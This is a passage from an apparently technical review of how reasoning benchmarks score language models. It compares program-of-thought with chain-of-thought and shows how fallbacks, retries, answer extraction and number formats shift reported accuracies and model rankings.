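Something else must have differed between the two conditions. Yue and colleagues may have generated new programs for the hybrid run, scored it with different software, or defined failure differently in the two conditions. For example, if a program prints the right answer and then crashes, an evaluator who reads the printed output will mark it correct under PoT, but a hybrid that checks for crashes will discard the answer and switch to CoT.

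For SimulEq, the PoT figure looks more suspicious than the hybrid one. At 48.2%, the 7-billion-parameter model would be better at writing these programs than both the 13-billion (40.3%) and 70-billion (45.3%) versions. The hybrid figure of 41.2% also matches the paper's main results. The MMLU-Math figures show no similar oddity, and the fall there remains unexplained.

A later study, *How Do Humans Write Code?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), supports the arithmetic. It compared PoT and hybrid decoding for two 7-billion-parameter MAmmoTH models on eight test sets. The hybrid scored higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other four. Several of the study's scores for the CodeLlama-based model are identical to those in the MAmmoTH paper, so the Mistral-based model is the more independent check. That model averaged 67.3% with PoT and 68.7% with the hybrid.

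Most gains in both papers are small. The exception is NumGLUE, where the hybrid added 9 to 13 points for every model in the MAmmoTH paper. Li and colleagues point out that NumGLUE contains many questions about what one sentence implies about another, which are hard to express as programs. On these questions, a failed program is a useful sign that the model should have written prose.

But many wrong programs run without errors, and hybrid decoding keeps their answers. Li and colleagues found that, averaged over five test sets, one model got 8.3% of questions right with CoT but wrong with PoT, and the other got 7.0%. Hybrid decoding can recover the correct CoT answers to these questions only when the program fails to run.

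Even a small gain from the fallback can change which method comes first. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the 7-billion-parameter MAmmoTH scored 43.7% with CoT, 43.3% with PoT and 44.5% with the hybrid. CoT therefore beats PoT by one question if failed programs count as wrong, but loses by two if they fall back to CoT.

### Retrying with the error message

In a retry, the evaluator sends the failed program back to the model with the error message and asks for a corrected version. This doesn't leak the reference answer, because the evaluator can detect a crash without knowing the correct answer. Retrying after every wrong answer would leak information about it, because a retry would reveal that the previous answer was wrong.

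Pan and colleagues call their version self-refinement. The model receives its faulty formulation, the solver's message, and examples of common mistakes with their corrections, then revises the formulation. This repeats until the solver returns no error or the model reaches the limit on revisions.

Self-refinement raised execution rates more than accuracy. The table shows the execution rate and the score with failures counted as wrong, before and after refinement. The last column estimates how many points refinement would add if CoT were already answering the failed questions. This estimate assumes that CoT does as well on the repaired questions as on the other failed questions.

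| Model and dataset | Execution rate | Score, failures wrong | Estimated gain with CoT fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 32.6% → 39.8% | 19.6% → 23.4% | 1.3 points |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 79.9% → 85.8% | 64.2% → 68.6% | none |
| GPT-3.5, AR-LSAT | 11.3% → 21.8% | 6.5% → 13.1% | 4.4 points |
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | 66.7% → 84.3% | 41.2% → 54.2% | 2.4 points |

With GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, about half of the repaired formulations gave the right answer. The others ran but gave wrong answers. This fits Pan and colleagues' explanation that the solver's message helps the model write valid logic but doesn't indicate whether the logic matches the question. They also found that accuracy on FOLIO tended to level off after the first rounds while the execution rate kept rising.

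How much a retry helps depends on how the failed program would otherwise be scored. For GPT-3.5 on FOLIO, refinement raises the score by 13 points if failures count as wrong, but by only about 2 if CoT answers those problems instead. For GPT-4 on FOLIO, the repaired formulations were right about as often as CoT, so they made no difference to the combined score. A paper that reports a large gain from retries should therefore state how failures were scored before retries were added.

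Newer systems let the model run code, read the result and continue writing, so it can retry failed code within a single response. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this and collected 960 responses to 60 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition. The model got 345 responses right, and 39.4% of those contained at least one piece of code that had failed. Marking every response with failed code as wrong would cut the model's accuracy from 35.9% to about 21.8%.

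Bai and colleagues suggest that error messages help by making the model reflect on its code and revise it. Their figures give this only limited support. The last piece of code ran in 65.5% of the correct responses, and all the code ran in 60.6%, so only about 5% had an early failure followed by a final program that worked. In the other 34.5% of correct responses, the last program failed. Some of these answers may have come from earlier code that did run, but others probably came from ordinary prose reasoning, with the model in effect falling back to CoT without the evaluator asking for it.

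When all the code in a response ran, the answer was right about 49% of the time, compared with 26% when some of it failed. But 36.0% of the incorrect responses had no code failures. For this kind of system, the evaluator should score the final answer and keep the execution record as a diagnostic.

### Asking the model to simulate its own code

An evaluator without a working interpreter could ask the model to read its program and work out the output. Gao and colleagues tested this with Codex on GSM8K, using the model in place of Python for every program. The score fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, below the 65.6% that Codex achieved with chain-of-thought prompting.

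As a failure policy, simulation would apply only to the programs that did not run. The study by Tong and colleagues, described in the first section, sets an upper limit on how much this could help. In 1.61% of all cases, simulation gave the right answer and execution did not. Execution missed the right answer in about 51% of cases, so simulation recovered roughly one in 32 of those. As a fallback, it could have raised the 48.8% score for executed code to 50.5% at most.

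The real gain would be smaller because the 1.61% includes programs that ran and returned a wrong answer, which a fallback would not change. Tong and colleagues also note that the model may sometimes have ignored the code and solved the problem directly, in which case its answer is effectively a CoT answer.

Simulation is more useful for isolating the interpreter's contribution, as in the first section, than for scoring failures. Codex's results on GSM8K suggest that plain CoT is the better substitute if the aim is just to answer a question whose program failed. On Tong and colleagues' algorithmic tasks, simulation and plain CoT were about equally accurate.

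### Old prompts on new models

A fallback can also hide that a method has stopped working. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, reran three older solver-based methods on five recent models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The methods were Logic-LM, LINC and CLOVER. LINC generates several translations of a problem and takes a majority vote over the prover's results. CLOVER translates sentences piece by piece and checks candidate formulas with a solver.

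Logic-LM's original prompts often failed with these models. The models solved the problem directly or added explanations instead of following the pattern in the examples, and Logic-LM's parser could not read the result. Canoğlu and Qara kept the examples, solvers and parser unchanged, but added instructions at the end of the prompt telling the model to write only the formulation, under exactly the specified headings, without explaining its reasoning or answering the question. They also added similar instructions to Logic-LM's fallback CoT prompts. CLOVER needed patches too, while LINC's prompts worked unchanged.

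Without the patches, the result would have depended heavily on the failure policy. An evaluator who counted unreadable formulations as wrong would have seen very low scores and might have concluded that newer models are bad at logic. With the fallback on and the CoT answers readable, the same formulations would have received CoT's answers, and the final score could have looked normal even at an execution rate of zero, where the "solver" score is the same as CoT's.

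Canoğlu and Qara avoid this problem by reporting the execution rate, executable accuracy and final accuracy separately. They kept the CoT fallback on for Logic-LM and CLOVER. The final accuracies, averaged over the five models, were:

| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 81.6% | 73.9% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 96.4% | 64.8% |
| CLOVER | 76.0% | 93.6% | 72.6% |
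| CoT | 80.9% | 87.0% | 65.0% |

On FOLIO, Logic-LM is the only one of the three older methods that beats CoT. But its execution rate was lower than LINC's, and CoT answered the questions for which its programs failed to run. Canoğlu and Qara describe no such fallback for LINC, so we can't tell from the final scores whether Logic-LM's translations were better than LINC's. CLOVER also had a fallback but finished last, so a fallback alone doesn't ensure a high score.

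The order is very different on ProofWriter, a set of artificial problems with facts and rules, where Logic-LM trails LINC by about 15 points. The same five models produced both sets of translations, so the cause is probably Logic-LM's prompts or Pyke, its solver for that dataset, rather than the models' ability to write logic.

Canoğlu and Qara turned self-refinement off and describe this as Logic-LM's strongest setting, which is surprising because refinement raised execution rates in 2023. However, the estimates above suggest that refinement adds little on FOLIO when CoT answers the questions whose programs fail, so turning it off probably did not lower Logic-LM's score much there. Their own method could retry a malformed response once, but only 34 of 4,085 responses needed a retry.

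### Whether the fallback is part of the method

The case for including the fallback is mostly practical. People who use a solver-based system want an answer, so switching to CoT after a crash is more useful than returning an error message. The switch uses only information available at the time. As NumGLUE shows, a crash can also indicate that a question is unsuitable for a program, and using that signal is a real advantage of combining the methods. The comparison remains fair because the combined system can still lose to CoT if the programs that run are often wrong.

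The objection is that the score is then a poor measure of the solver. With GPT-3.5 on AR-LSAT, CoT supplied 44 of the 59 correct answers credited to Logic-LM. A better CoT model would have raised the method's score without improving any formulations. The arrangement is also one-sided because only the solver gets help from the other method.

Part of the gain may also come from having a second attempt, whatever method is used for it. Canoğlu and Qara's own system provides a test of this, because it works in the opposite order. The model first writes a step-by-step proof and gives a verdict, and a theorem prover takes over if the verdict is "uncertain". The prover uses the original premises and any steps of the model's proof that it has verified. Averaged over four datasets, the model's first verdict was right 83.6% of the time. Letting the prover make a second attempt from the premises alone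 raised this to 90.3%, and adding the verified steps raised it to 91.0%. So the second attempt accounts for 6.7 of the 7.4 points gained, and the verified steps, which are the more original part of the method, for only 0.7. The verified steps added more on the two hardest datasets, between one and two points.

The objection about credit is right, but labeling the score properly answers it without removing the fallback. "Logic-LM with CoT fallback: 43.0%" fairly describes a combined system, while "Solver: 43.0%, CoT: 35.1%" wrongly suggests that the solver answered all the questions. The solver's score alone, with failures counted as wrong, is 19.6%.

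The labels matter more as CoT improves. Suppose a newer model wrote formulations no better than GPT-4's but scored 90% with CoT on AR-LSAT, both on questions whose formulations ran and on questions whose formulations failed. The combined system would score about 80%, up from 43%. All of that gain would come from CoT, and the solver would now be replacing CoT's answers with less accurate ones.

The fallback also uses more model calls. On AR-LSAT, GPT-4 wrote a formulation for every question and then a CoT answer for the 67% whose formulations failed, or about 1.67 calls per question, while the CoT baseline used one. With a similar number of calls, CoT could have answered some questions several times and taken the most common answer, which might have closed part of the 8-point gap. The extra calls are a weaker explanation for the lead on FOLIO, which was just as large even though the fallback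 needed only 1.2 calls per question.

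## Reading the chosen option in multiple-choice questions

A program can run without errors and return the right value, yet the evaluator may be unable to compare that value with the answer key. Suppose a question asks for the probability of drawing a red marble from a bag of 4 red and 8 blue ones, and the options are (A) 1/4, (B) 1/3, (C) 1/2 and (D) 2/3. The program returns 0.333, but the answer key contains only the letter B. CoT rarely has this problem, because the model can read the options and usually ends with a letter.

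### From a number to a letter

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator's software to pick the option nearest to the program's output. This converts 0.333 to B, but also every other value between about 0.292 and 0.417. A program that miscounts the marbles as 13 returns 4/13, or 0.308, and is still marked correct. The rule can also turn a right answer into a wrong letter. A program that gives the probability as a percentage returns 33.3, which is nearest to D. A tolerance prevents both mistakes. The software accepts an option only if it lies within, say, 0.001 of the output, and otherwise records no usable answer.

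Another remedy is to send the output back to the model and ask for the closest option. This method can handle percentages, clock times and options written in words, which a numerical rule can't. But the prompt also includes the question, so the model could solve the problem again instead of matching the output to an option. If the program wrongly returned 0.5, the model might still choose the correct option, B.

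The evaluator can also ask for a program that returns the letter itself:

```python
options = {"A": 1/4, "B": 1/3, "C": 1/2, "D": 2/3}
p = 4 / 13
ans = min(options, key=lambda letter: abs(options[letter] - p))
```

This program returns "B" despite the miscount. It applies the same nearest-value rule as before, but now the evaluator sees the 0.308 only if the software also logs `p`. The model can also skip the calculation and write `ans = "B"`, which is the hard-coding described earlier.

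Chen and colleagues used a second prompt for AQuA, where each question has five options. Their worked examples teach the model to signal when the program's output needs further reasoning. When it does, the model receives the question again with a line that begins "according to the program" and gives the value. With Codex, PoT scored 54.1% on the 253 test questions and CoT scored 45.3%.

Some of PoT's correct letters must have followed wrong values, although the paper doesn't count these cases. If the second prompt did no better than chance after a wrong value, it would pick the right letter 20% of the time, and a score of 54.1% would mean that only about 43% of the programs had found the right value. CoT also gets some letters right by chance, and the same correction would lower its score to about 32%, so PoT's lead would grow from 9 points to 11.

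The second prompt may do better than chance, however. Codex got 29.5% of the AQuA questions right when it answered without reasoning. If it also picked the right option at that rate after a program produced a wrong value, only about 35% of the programs produced the right value, and the lead over the corrected CoT score would be about 3 points. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show how much of the result could depend on the second prompt. The paper doesn't measure that prompt's effect separately.

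TIGER-AI-Lab's code repository for *Program of Thoughts* (2022) lists an AQuA score of 0.541 with worked examples in the prompt and 0.438 without them. Only the command for the lower score includes an option called "--relaxed", and the instructions don't explain what it relaxes, so the two scores may have been calculated under different rules. The comparison with CoT without examples is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues took the 31.9% baseline from an earlier paper. Some of PoT's 12-point lead in this setting could come from more lenient scoring.

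Yue and colleagues' MAmmoTH models are also given a follow-up prompt when a program's output has to be matched to an option. In the AQuA comparison described earlier, the 7-billion-parameter model got only one more question right with CoT than with PoT, so one follow-up answer could have changed the order. The follow-up prompt might also help explain why hybrid decoding lowered that model's score on MMLU-Math, which is also multiple-choice. If the follow-up worked differently in the two runs, the same programs could have led to different letters.

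### One ambiguous response, several readers

Reading a letter from prose looks easier than converting a number, but the response may contain several letters, or none. Consider this answer to the marble question:

> Four of the 12 marbles are red, so the probability is 4/12, or one third. The answer is C.

The reasoning supports B, and the last sentence chooses C. There are several ways to read such a response, and they need not agree:

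| Reader | How it works | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Searches for phrases such as "the answer is" followed by a letter | C |
| Option probabilities | Puts "Answer:" straight after the question and compares how likely the model is to continue with A, B, C or D | Any letter, because this method never uses the response |
| Trained extractor | A small model, trained for this task, returns a letter or "no valid answer" | Probably C, though it should report no valid answer |
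| General model as reader | A language model sees the response and the reference answer, and judges whether they match | Incorrect, if its instructions are to judge only the final answer |
| A second answer | The model reads its own response and then answers again | Possibly B |

A careful person would probably say the response has no valid answer. Scoring it as C is also defensible, because the model committed to a letter. Scoring it as B is harder to justify, because the evaluator would be choosing between the model's two answers, and B happens to be the correct one.

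Another response might end "so the probability is one third" without mentioning a letter. A person or a language model could easily match this answer to an option, but a pattern that searches for letters would find nothing.

### Agreement with human readers

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared three of these methods with human readers. Eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from a corrected version of MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Four people then read a sample of 1,000 responses, split evenly among four kinds of prompt, and labelled each response with a letter or "no valid answer".

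The table shows how closely each method agrees with the human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would occur by chance. A score of 100 means perfect agreement. The trained extractor is xFinder, in two sizes.

| Method | No format instruction | CoT | Fixed answer format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Option probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
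| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Pattern matching and both versions of xFinder did worst on CoT responses, which puts CoT at a disadvantage in comparisons with PoT. A CoT response may discuss all four options before settling on one, whereas a program that prints one letter leaves little to misread. The evaluator's software can therefore lose a sound CoT answer by picking out the wrong letter or none, much as a crash can lose a sound PoT answer. The size of this effect on larger models is less certain, since Molfese and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters.

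A more basic flaw of option probabilities is that they measure what the model would answer without any reasoning, so an evaluator who uses them is no longer testing CoT. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) found that average accuracy on MMLU across 36 open-weight models was 39.9% when they compared the probabilities of the options, and 62.0% when the models could reason before stating an answer.

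*xFinder* (2024) reports that the 500-million-parameter version of its trained extractor extracted 93.42% of answers correctly, compared with 74.38% for the best set of patterns from three common evaluation toolkits. Molfese and colleagues found a much smaller advantage over patterns, perhaps partly because they wrote 18 patterns to suit sample responses they had looked at, while the toolkits' patterns were ready-made. The two studies also used different responses and measures. Still, it seems that an evaluator who reads some of the responses before writing the patterns can close much of the gap.

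xFinder's main weakness is that it finds answers where there are none. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning contradicted the final letter, as in the marble example. The 8-billion-parameter version labelled only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. Of another 1,000 responses that argued for several options at once, it caught 10.9%. The smaller version caught fewer than 1% of either kind.

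Another test suggests that the larger extractor sometimes solves the question itself. Molfese and colleagues wrote deliberately ambiguous responses that should all have been read as "no valid answer". With one wording, the larger version assigned a letter to 58.9% of them, and 68.2% of those letters matched the answer key, so about 40% of the responses would have been scored as correct. With a different wording, the smaller version assigned a letter to 96.9%, but only 23.1% of those letters were right, about what guessing would achieve.

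Molfese and colleagues designed these cases to fool the extractor, so the error rates do not measure how often it fails in practice. But the same fault was the main source of disagreement on ordinary responses, where xFinder tended to supply a letter when people saw no valid answer. Supplying a letter in such cases inflates scores, whereas a pattern that fails to find an answer lowers them.

### When pattern matching changes the ranking

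Reading errors lower some models' scores more than others, because each model formats its answers differently. These errors can therefore change the ranking.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, includes a small test of this. It takes three other models and 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. The prompt asked the models to answer with "the answer is X". A pattern matcher, a panel of three language models and a person then scored the same responses. These are the accuracies on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, where MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions:

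| Benchmark | Model | Pattern matching | Language-model panel | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80% | 80.0% | 80% |
| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 79% | 84.0% | 85% |
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 84% | 88.7% | 89% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-27B | 59% | 61.0% | 59% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3-32B | 59% | 73.7% | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 66.3% | 66% |
| GPQA | Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 46.3% | 46% |
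| GPQA | Qwen-3-32B | 54% | 64.0% | 62% |
| GPQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 49.3% | 50% |

On MMLU, Gemma leads Qwen by one question under pattern matching but trails by five when a person reads the answers. According to the report, Gemma followed the requested format more strictly, and the patterns missed variations such as bold, italic or boxed answers. A hundred questions is too few to show which model knows more, but every method scored the same responses, so the reversal can only come from how they were read. On the full MMLU, the panel scored Qwen at 84.0% and Gemma at 80.4%, the same order the human reader found.

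The effect on MMLU-Pro is larger, though the report doesn't single it out. Gemma and Qwen tie at 59% when the patterns are used, but Qwen leads by 14 points when the human reads the answers. Llama also moves from behind Gemma to ahead of it on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

The extraction rule can also change the ranking of models from the same family. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, the study of five extraction rules mentioned in the first section, included three sizes of Qwen3. On MMLU, a strict rule ranked the 8-billion-parameter model first and the 14-billion-parameter model last, while a broader version of the same rule reversed their positions. On MMLU-Pro, the same change raised the score of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, from 15.3% to 68.4%.

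One response from Qwen3-32B shows how rules for reading the chosen option can disagree. The strict rule found no answer, while the broader one picked up a letter from the middle of the model's reasoning. A rule for a requested format returned the text of an option instead of its letter, and another rule found the right letter. The last rule took the final standalone capital letter, which was the "C" in a unit of measurement.

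### Failures that a parsing log misses

The largest set of figures comes from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who ran their 36 models on 15 benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. They asked each model to finish with "Final answer: X" and limited responses to 2,048 tokens. This is the share of responses in which their parser could not find an answer, for a selection of models:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
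|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.3% | 1.6% | 17.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3 3B | 8.1% | 21.8% | 47.4% | 32.4% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 94.1% | 69.9% | 83.0% |

For most of these models, parsing failures are rare on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and much more common on the two hardest benchmarks. Responses that reached the token limit may explain part of the difference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used another language model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Super, to check the answers, and it accepted the answer in about 44% of OLMo-3 32B's GPQA responses that the parser could not read. If those judgments are reliable, the token limit can't explain all of OLMo-3 32B's failures.

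Qwen-3 32B has a failure rate of only 0.1% on MMLU in this table, but its MMLU score was 27.9 points lower under pattern matching than when Nemotron read the same responses. Across the six multiple-choice benchmarks, it lost an average of 23.8 points. Parsing failures accounted for only 0.5 of those points, and the rest were lost after parsing, when the software compared the extracted text with the answer key. On average, the model fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36.

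A likely cause is that the parser captured everything after "Final answer:". If the model wrote "B) 1/3" or put the letter in a box, the parser would extract an answer that was not identical to "B". The loss depends on the model, the prompt and the matching rule. In *EuroLLM-22B*, the same model lost only six points on MMLU with a different prompt and different matching patterns.

Coverage can look almost perfect even when a quarter of the answers are lost. An evaluator who counts any extracted text as usable would report 99.9% coverage for Qwen-3 32B on MMLU. It is safer to count an answer as usable only if the software has reduced it to one of the permitted letters.

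Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose replacing the patterns with BERT-as-a-Judge, a small classifier with 210 million parameters. It takes the question, the response and the reference answer, and predicts whether the response is correct. They trained it on about a million examples that Nemotron had labelled. On multiple-choice benchmarks, its predictions matched Nemotron's labels 97.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for pattern matching.

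They also tried using the classifier only when the parser found nothing. This runs the classifier less often, but it raised agreement to just 90.5%. As with hybrid decoding, the fallback can't correct undetected errors, and most of the errors on multiple-choice questions came from answers that the parser had found but failed to match.

The 97.7% needs careful interpretation because Nemotron supplied both the training and test labels. On MMLU, the classifier agreed with Nemotron 98.5% of the time, while Nemotron agreed with human readers 96.4% of the time. Because the classifier was trained on Nemotron's labels, it will have learned some of Nemotron's mistakes.

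### Whether following the format should count

Protocol violations should be reported separately from accuracy, as with code fences, because a score that mixes knowledge with formatting measures neither well. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma and Qwen tied at 59% even though Qwen gave more correct answers, because Gemma followed the format better. One could object, as with code fences, that following instructions is part of what a good model should do, and this has some force. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that formatting belongs in tests designed for it, such as IFEval, which checks whether models obey explicit instructions. It should not have much influence on other scores when the differences are as small as bold or italic type.

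Evaluators should be lenient about format only when the model's choice is clear, as it is with a boxed "B". If a response argues for B but then states C, counting it as B requires the evaluator to decide what the model should have said.

Strict format rules can also change a model's reasoning. Molfese and colleagues found that the models they tested scored 1.7 points lower on the corrected MMLU with a fixed answer format than with no format instruction, when xFinder was used to extract the answers. The gap was 2.5 points on science and mathematics questions. These results seem to suggest that an evaluator must choose between good reasoning and readable answers.

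Results from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that scores suffer when a model has no room to reason, not when it must end with an answer in a set form. They compared three instructions: give only the final answer, reason freely but end with the final answer in a set form, or respond in any way. Average scores on MMLU-Pro were 38.0%, 44.3% and 42.6%, respectively. The second instruction did slightly better than the third on all six multiple-choice benchmarks, so there is little reason not to ask for a clear final line.

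### Asking the model to answer again

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* proposes Answer Regeneration, a method that needs no extraction rules for multiple-choice questions. The evaluator turns off the model's reasoning mode and gives it the original question and the model's earlier response, followed by "Answer:". The software then compares the probabilities of the options. This keeps the convenience of option probabilities but lets the model use the reasoning it has already written.

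On MMLU, regeneration beat the best extraction rule by 1.2 to 5.0 points for all five models. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which the paper takes as a sign of accuracy. That argument is weak, because an evaluation shouldn't be judged accurate for producing the ranking people expected. A human check of 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed provides better evidence. Regeneration matched the human reading far more often than extraction did.

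The paper acknowledges that the regenerated answer can differ from the one the model stated. This is the main problem with any second call, because the model may correct its answer instead of repeating it. Qwen3-32B can answer 78.4% of MMLU questions correctly without reasoning, so a second call could often produce the right letter even if the first response were useless. The method also supplies answers for the 2.8% to 6.8% of responses that the token limit cut off before the model had finished thinking.

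Changing the model used in the second step helps to separate reading from solving. When Qwen3-32B wrote the responses, replacing it in the second step with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters lowered the score slightly, from 87.1% to 86.3%. A model that small is unlikely to be solving many of the questions, so most of the answers must already have been in the responses. But when the much weaker R1-Llama-8B wrote the responses, replacing it in the second step with Qwen3-32B raised the score from 68.8% to 72.1%. The responses had not changed, so the stronger model was either reading them better or fixing some of the answers.

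A second call can also do damage. When R1-Qwen3-8B supplied the final answers for Qwen3-14B's responses, the score fell from 85.0% to 81.0%.

Giving only one method the extra call can distort a comparison of reasoning methods. PoT often needs one to turn a number into a letter, while the evaluator may read CoT's answers with a simple pattern. In an invented example with 200 questions, PoT finds the right value for 120. CoT reaches the right option for 136, but the pattern fails to read 8 of those. Suppose a second call keeps every right answer, recovers the unreadable ones, and repairs a quarter of the wrong ones.

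| Who gets the second call | PoT | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| PoT only, with patterns for CoT | 70% | 64% |
| Both methods | 70% | 76% |
| Neither, with careful reading of both | 60% | 68% |

PoT scores six points higher than CoT when only PoT gets the second call, and six or eight points lower when both methods get the same treatment. Ten points of PoT's 70% come from the repairs rather than from the programs. If PoT needs a second call, the evaluator can give CoT one as well, and keep the program's original value and CoT's original final line. Comparing these with the final letters shows how many answers the second call changed for each method.

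## Extracting and matching numeric answers

Unlike a multiple-choice letter, a numeric answer can't be checked against a short list of options, so the evaluator has to decide which number in the response is the answer and how close it must be to the reference to count as equal. Reading the wrong number mostly lowers CoT scores, because the prose contains other numbers besides the answer. Misjudging equality can lower either method's scores, depending on how the benchmark's developers wrote the answer key.

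### Finding the number

A common rule takes the last number in the response as the answer. It works for "The answer is 21", but in "The lower shelf holds 21 books and the upper one holds 29" it picks 29, which is wrong if the question asked about the lower shelf. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give a real example from GPT-4 Turbo in *Can LLMs Reason in the Wild with Programs?*: "James made a total commission of $17,500 from selling 10 cars." The reference answer is 17500, but the rule picks 10.

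Evaluators can make the answer easier to find by asking the model to put a fixed phrase before it or a box around it. The box is made with a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, and many models use it without being asked. Boxing can fail when a question has several answers. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the reference answer was a list of ten numbers, and the model put five of them in one box and five in another. One rule-based checker accepted this response and two others rejected it.

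With PoT, the evaluator usually doesn't have to search for the answer, because it can read the variable `ans` directly. It still has to search if it reads printed output and the program also prints intermediate results.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much requiring a fixed phrase can lower a model's score. The company, which hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard that included 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH. Models had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Five worked examples in the prompt showed this format, but many models did not follow it. A user, ChuckMcSneed, asked in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* why that model's score was so low, and the leaderboard's staff replied that correct answers in any other format did not count.

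Hugging Face then replaced the old software with Math-Verify, its own library for extracting and comparing mathematical answers, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or about 61 problems. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in boxes, which the old software could not read. The top 20 changed almost completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead.

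Those gains came from several fixes at once, because Math-Verify also compares sets, matrices and rounded decimals that the old software could not. Hugging Face reports only the change in scores, so we can't tell how many wrong answers the new software accepts.

### Separators and an apparent language gap

Number formats differ between countries, and extraction software often assumes the English format. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects scores on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. Eleven models all scored at least 94% in English, but some did much worse in other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French.

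The researchers had started with a widely used script from Kaggle, a data-science site. It looks for a fixed answer phrase in each language and returns nothing if the phrase is missing. Otherwise it deletes all commas, takes the last number after the phrase, and treats a dot as a decimal point. If a French response gives two thousand as "2.000" or "2 000", the script returns 2 or 000, respectively. Models answering in Bengali often used Bengali numerals, which also didn't match the reference.

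Peter and colleagues replaced this with a looser rule that takes the last number anywhere in the response, allows for other separators and converts Bengali numerals. Separately, they corrected translation errors and ambiguous questions. Their results show the effect of each change:

| Model and language | Original | New extraction only | Corrected questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
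| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano, French | 82.0% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, French | 90.8% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% |

Extraction accounts for a little over half of GPT-5's gap between English and French, and the faulty questions account for most of the rest. On the original questions in French, GPT-5 trails the much smaller GPT-5 Nano by five questions under the old rule but leads it by three under the new one. DeepSeek R1 gains nothing from the new rule, so its lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 10.8 points to 0.8.

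Peter and colleagues say that converting Bengali numerals raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 45.2% to 91.2%, but the table shows that about 5 of those 46 points came from the corrected questions. The table doesn't distinguish the effect of the answer phrase from that of the separators.

These faults would have distorted a comparison between CoT and PoT. Python writes decimals with a dot and, by default, leaves out thousands separators, whatever the language of the question. An evaluator who used the Kaggle script for CoT and read PoT's answers from a variable might have wrongly concluded that programs help models reason in French. A script that treated every dot as a thousands separator would instead penalize PoT, because it would turn a program's 21.0 into 210. Peter and colleagues warn that their rule needs revision before anyone uses it on other tasks. It assumes, for example, that every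 answer is a whole number.

### Strict and soft scores for the same answers

Yang and colleagues report the largest effect of extraction on a single score. They had models solve problems by writing programs, reading the output and then submitting a final answer. On GSM8K, the instructions and examples called for only the number, but the models often returned a sentence, which was marked wrong under strict scoring.

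The "soft" score counts an answer as correct if the reference number appears anywhere in the submitted text. It has nothing to do with numerical tolerance. These are the GSM8K results when the model also had to choose the kind of program to write:

| Model | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.6% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.1% | 90.4% |
| Command R+ | 8.0% | 66.5% |
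| TIGER-IPJ-8B | 73.9% | 74.1% |

TIGER-IPJ-8B, a small model that Yang and colleagues trained on examples of this task, beats GPT-4o by 60 points under strict scoring but loses by 21 under soft scoring. When the researchers told the models which kind of program to write, GPT-4o's scores were even further apart, at 8.0% under strict scoring and 98.3% under soft.

The paper's abstract cites a drop of at least 50% in GSM8K accuracy as a sign that models have overfitted to popular problems. The suggested cause is training on GSM8K's worked solutions, which would make models explain their answers even when told not to. That may be right, but the drop provides very little evidence about GPT-4o's ability to solve the problems, because its soft score is in line with the over 90% that leading models score with ordinary CoT.

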